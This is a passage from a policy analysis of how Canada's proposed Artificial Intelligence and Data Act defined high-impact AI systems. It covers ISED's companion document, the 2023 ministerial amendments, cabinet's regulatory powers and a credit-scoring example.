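ISED wrote *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)*, archived by AGORA, to reassure members of the public who worried about harm from AI, as well as researchers and companies who feared inflexible rules. The department argued that defining high-impact systems by regulation would identify precisely which systems needed the rules, fit with foreign frameworks such as the EU's AI Act, and allow updates as the technology advanced.

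The government's point about foreign frameworks had some merit, because European legislators were still negotiating their own text. Its argument about precision was weaker, since a bill with no criteria is less precise than a bill with a few. The bill could also have included some criteria and still allowed for updates.

ISED then listed seven factors that it would examine in deciding which systems were high-impact:

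- evidence of a risk to health, safety or human rights, from either the intended purpose or unintended consequences;
- the severity of the possible harm;
- the scale of use;
- the nature of any harm that had already happened;
- how far people could realistically opt out;
- imbalances of economic or social circumstances, or the age of those affected;
- how well another law already regulated the risk.

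These factors partly addressed Teresa Scassa's objection that AIDA covered impact but not risk. They also suited cases like résumé screening, where applicants usually cannot opt out of having the employer's software read their applications. But ISED did not explain how it would weigh severe harm to a few people against slight harm to millions.

Its four examples of systems "of interest" were more informative: systems that screen people for jobs or for services such as credit; biometric systems that identify people or infer things about them; systems that influence behaviour on a large scale, such as those that recommend online content; and systems critical to health and safety, such as self-driving cars and hospital triage software.

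The timetable allowed six months for consultation, twelve for drafting, three for consultation on the drafts and three more before the first regulations took effect. This schedule would begin only when the bill became law, so ISED expected nothing to be in force before 2025. Even then, it planned to focus at first on education and voluntary compliance.

ISED also promised to consult broadly on which systems should count as high-impact, and then to allow 60 days for comment on the draft regulations, twice the federal standard. These commitments addressed the fear that the public would not be consulted. But the consultation would have come after Parliament had passed the bill, so MPs would have voted without knowing what the public thought its central term should mean.

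None of this was legally binding. Cabinet could have dropped a factor, left out one of the four areas or shortened the consultation without breaking AIDA. Sookman (2023), in *AIDA Companion Document*, called the government's document an "information and marketing document" that did not answer the fundamental criticisms. That is a little harsh, because a company planning a product could learn a good deal from it. In June 2022, the lawyer for the résumé-screening firm could not have said whether the software was high-impact. After reading the document, the lawyer could have said that it probably would be, though the firm could not have relied on that in court. The document changed even less about democratic accountability, since cabinet would have made the same decisions under the same powers.

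### Amendments in the middle of the hearings

On 26 September 2023 the minister, François-Philippe Champagne, told the industry committee that he intended to amend AIDA. Openparliament.ca shows that he planned to table the text at clause-by-clause study, when a committee votes on each provision, and that the Conservative MP Bernard Généreux complained that the amendments would "essentially define the bill" and that members had no copy. Two days later the committee adopted a motion asking for drafts. The minister sent an overview of the amendments in early October and their full text on 28 November.

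In his November letter, the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry wrote that stakeholders and parliamentarians had most consistently asked for more clarity. Bahr-Gedalia (2024), writing for the Canadian Chamber of Commerce, also wanted clarity and argued that the bill itself should define high-impact systems so that companies would know their obligations. Because so many people made the same demand, there is no good evidence that the 2022 report in particular caused the change.

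The late text raised a separate accountability problem. The House had approved the bill in principle in April, when it contained no list of systems, and many witnesses had testified about AIDA before the text appeared. The British Columbia Civil Liberties Association (BCCLA, 2023) published a letter in which civil society groups asked the committee to send AIDA back for full public consultation, restart the hearings and recall witnesses. But the minister argued that delay would leave AI unregulated in Canada for "many more years".

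The bill stayed with the committee for another thirteen months, until the session ended, and later witnesses discussed the new text. MPs therefore had time to examine the list, which the tabled bill had lacked. But only invited witnesses speak at committee hearings, and the groups behind the letter wanted a process open to everyone else.

### Seven classes of use

Under the new definition, a system was high-impact if one could reasonably conclude that at least one of its intended uses fell within one of the seven classes in a schedule to the Act.

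| Class | Uses it covered |
|---|---|
| Employment | Decisions on recruitment, referral, hiring, pay, promotion, training, apprenticeship, transfer or termination |
| Services | Whether to provide services to an individual, of what type, at what cost and in what order of priority |
| Biometrics | Identifying people, except to authenticate them with their consent; assessing behaviour or state of mind |
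| Online content | Moderating or ranking content on platforms such as search engines and social media |
| Health care and emergencies | Health care and emergency services, except uses that already fall under the rules for medical devices |
| Courts and administrative bodies | Decisions about an individual who is a party to proceedings |
| Policing | Helping peace officers to enforce the law |

For some companies, the amendments would have settled whether their systems were high-impact. The employment class covered any use "in matters relating to" hiring decisions, so the résumé-screening firm could no longer have argued that its software was excluded because it only sorted applications for human recruiters. In notes attached to the amendments, the minister specifically mentioned systems that rank applicants.

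The list included classes for courts and policing, although the act still excluded federal institutions. The minister explained that these classes were aimed at the companies that sell such systems. A firm that marketed facial recognition to police across Canada would have had to assess it for bias, but AIDA would not have regulated a federal police force that used it. The list had no class for self-driving cars, although ISED had named them as a system of interest eight months earlier.

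Critics disagreed about whether the list was too short or too long. The Dais and Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Submission on the Proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* (2023) responded to the October overview. The two institutes welcomed the move from self-evaluation to listed classes, but feared an "over-correction" that would leave out important uses, such as AI in financial services or immigration. Three of Stevens's co-authors, Tessono, Solomun and Andrey, were named as participants in a roundtable that preceded the submission, but Stevens was not.

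The institutes' fear about financial services seems mostly misplaced for lending. Whether to give someone a loan, and at what interest rate, is a decision about providing a service and its cost, and Sookman reads the class as including banking and insurance. The fear is more justified for financial systems that make no decision about an individual, such as software that trades shares. The institutes had a stronger case on immigration. A refugee claimant before a tribunal is a party to proceedings, but it is less clear that a visa applicant is. In any case, the list could not have extended AIDA to the immigration department itself.

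The two institutes also objected to the biometrics class because it included systems that claim to read a person's state of mind. Researchers have criticised these systems as pseudoscience, and the institutes wanted them banned. Listing them as high-impact uses would have allowed companies to sell them with safeguards.

Tessono told the committee, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that the European law had "stronger" thresholds because it named unacceptable systems, including social scoring, and set requirements for some systems that Canada would not treat as high-impact. She was right that Canada's bill did not ban such unacceptable systems. The difference is smaller for other systems, since the amendments would have required any AI system that people might mistake for a human to identify itself, even if it was not high-impact.

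Sookman (2023), by contrast, thought Canada's list went further than Europe's. In *Government proposals to amend AIDA*, he pointed out that the European proposal covered access to "essential" services, while the Canadian class covered services of any kind. He also objected to regulating content moderation through AIDA, because moderation affects freedom of speech and the government was already planning a separate law on online harms. Canada could therefore have had broader classes than Europe and fewer prohibitions.

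The breadth of the services class also made it less clear who was covered. A mortgage lender would have known it was covered, but an online shop that used AI to decide which customers received a discount might not have. The minister's notes offered some reassurance that a low-risk use would need only minimal effort to mitigate. Sookman replied that the notes had no legal effect. In a paper for the Macdonald-Laurier Institute, Sookman (2024) still argued that the list gave no clear guidance on what the government meant to regulate.

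### Cabinet's power over the list

A new section 36.1 would have allowed cabinet to add, vary or delete a class by regulation. Before doing so, cabinet had to take four factors into account:

- the risk of adverse impacts on the economy, society and individuals, including their health, safety and internationally recognised human rights;
- the severity and extent of those impacts;
- the social and economic circumstances of the people who might experience them;
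- whether another federal or provincial law already regulated the use adequately.

The November factors resemble the companion document's, though they don't list past harm, age or the chance to opt out separately. The important difference is that they would have been law. Sookman had complained after the October overview that the government offered no criteria for adding systems, and he called the November factors a significant improvement.

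He still thought they would constrain little, because cabinet had only to consider them, not satisfy them. Cabinet could have listed a use that another law already regulated well, as long as it had considered that law. The section also set no minimum level of harm. This is a fair reading, but the duty to consider would have had some legal effect. If cabinet had removed a class without considering the effect on human rights, an opponent would have had an argument to take to court that the tabled bill did not provide.

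A later cabinet could still have removed any of the original seven classes, such as hiring, without a vote in Parliament, provided it considered the four factors first. The Dais and the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy had proposed that the statute set out factors and a minimum list, with a power to add systems by regulation. Only Parliament could then have removed a class, but cabinet could still have responded quickly to a new technology, which would have met the government's argument about flexibility.

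### Duties that still depended on regulations

The amendments gave companies different duties according to their role. Anyone who first put a high-impact system on the market would have had to assess its possible adverse impacts, mitigate the risks and test whether the mitigation worked. The system had to be reliable, allow human oversight and come with a manual. A company that ran the system had to oversee it, let users give feedback and publish a plain-language description. If the system caused serious harm, the company had to stop using it until it had put better safeguards in place.

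The government's 2023 proposals described the work companies would have to do in much more detail than the tabled bill, but largely left out how they would have to do it. Of the eight requirements that a high-impact system had to meet before going on the market, six referred directly to regulations, and a seventh repeated requirements for machine learning models that did so too. Only the duty to test the mitigation measures included no such reference. One of the eight simply required the company to take "all measures prescribed by regulation", which would have let cabinet add duties that Parliament had never seen.

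The new rules for general-purpose systems, such as large chatbots, also left details to regulation. The statute itself would have required companies to make their best efforts to ensure that people could identify AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Regulations would have set any further measures and the qualifications of the outside assessor who checked compliance. They would also have set the compliance deadline for general-purpose and high-impact systems already on the market.

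Sookman wrote that regulations would establish all of the key obligations, with no principles to guide them. He overstated the first point, since the duties to test systems, publish descriptions and stop using a harmful system had content of their own. His point about principles is harder to answer, because the four factors governed only changes to the list, not the rules for systems on it. Sookman pointed to a British AI bill that set out principles for regulation, including safety, transparency, fairness and a burden on business in proportion to the benefits. AIDA could have done the same without specifying any technical details.

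The amendments resolved only some of the other gaps that Tessono and colleagues had found. The original section on anonymized data imposed a duty without setting a standard for it, and the amendments replaced that section and dropped the duty. Cabinet would still have classified violations as minor, serious or very serious, as Austin and colleagues show in their combined text, and would have kept the power to decide what could justify biased output.

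### Who classified a system

The October overview proposed removing the duty in section 7 to assess whether a system was high-impact, as Walsh (2023), a lawyer at Gowling WLG, reported. The November text removed it. A system's legal status would then have depended on its intended uses and the list, whether or not the company agreed.

In practice, companies would still have made the first judgment, because somebody has to compare a product with the list before selling it. A new section 14 allowed the AI and Data Commissioner to demand a company's assessment and required the Commissioner to say in writing, with reasons, whether they agreed with it. That would have given the company more certainty than the tabled bill, which let the minister see the company's reasons but did not require the minister to respond. But the section did not make the Commissioner's opinion binding on a court or give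 companies the right to request one.

The amendments also removed a useful requirement in AIDA as tabled, that companies record the reasons for their assessment even when they decided a system was not high-impact. The new record-keeping duties covered only high-impact systems, general-purpose systems, and models intended for high-impact systems. A company that wrongly placed its product outside these categories could have kept no record until the Commissioner asked for its assessment. Because there was still no public register, the Commissioner would also have struggled to know which companies to ask.

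The Commissioner would have gained investigative powers, including the power to enter business premises and test systems. If the minister requested an audit without reasonable grounds, the Commissioner would have had to refuse and explain why in writing. But the Commissioner would have remained an official in the minister's department, and if the minister appointed nobody, the minister would have exercised the Commissioner's powers. These changes would have made enforcement somewhat more independent of the minister, but the government would have kept the power to write the rules.

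### A credit-scoring system under the three versions

Suppose a company in Vancouver licenses a model to lenders across Canada. The model scores loan applicants on their income, payment history and postal code.

Under the tabled bill, the company would have had to assess whether the model was high-impact without any criteria for doing so. If the model was high-impact, the company would have had to mitigate bias without knowing whether it could keep using postal codes. An applicant could not have known whether any lender would have to publish a description of the system.

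The companion document made the answer to the first question fairly predictable, because ISED named credit as an example of a service that screening systems control access to. ISED also explained that using income in lending decisions could be justified, even though income often correlates with race and gender, because it is relevant to whether someone can repay a loan. Using stand-ins for race or gender as signs of creditworthiness would not be justified. Postal codes are a harder case, since they might help predict repayment and also reveal an applicant's likely race. In any case, a lender could not have used the document as a legal defence.

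The amendments would almost certainly have put the model on the list. The services class covered both the decision to lend and the cost of the loan, and the minister justified it partly by citing red-lining, the practice of denying services to people because of their neighbourhood. The company would have known that it had to assess the model, reduce bias, test the results and write a manual for lenders. Each lender would have had to oversee the model and publish a description of its use.

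Neither would have known which tests for bias were good enough. The question of postal codes also remained open, because cabinet kept the power to define a justification and the companion document's explanation did not become part of the bill. If the model gave unfairly low scores to a whole neighbourhood, the lender might not have had to tell the Commissioner, because the new duty to report applied to "serious harm". The amendments did not define that term, and the minister's examples were death and bodily harm.
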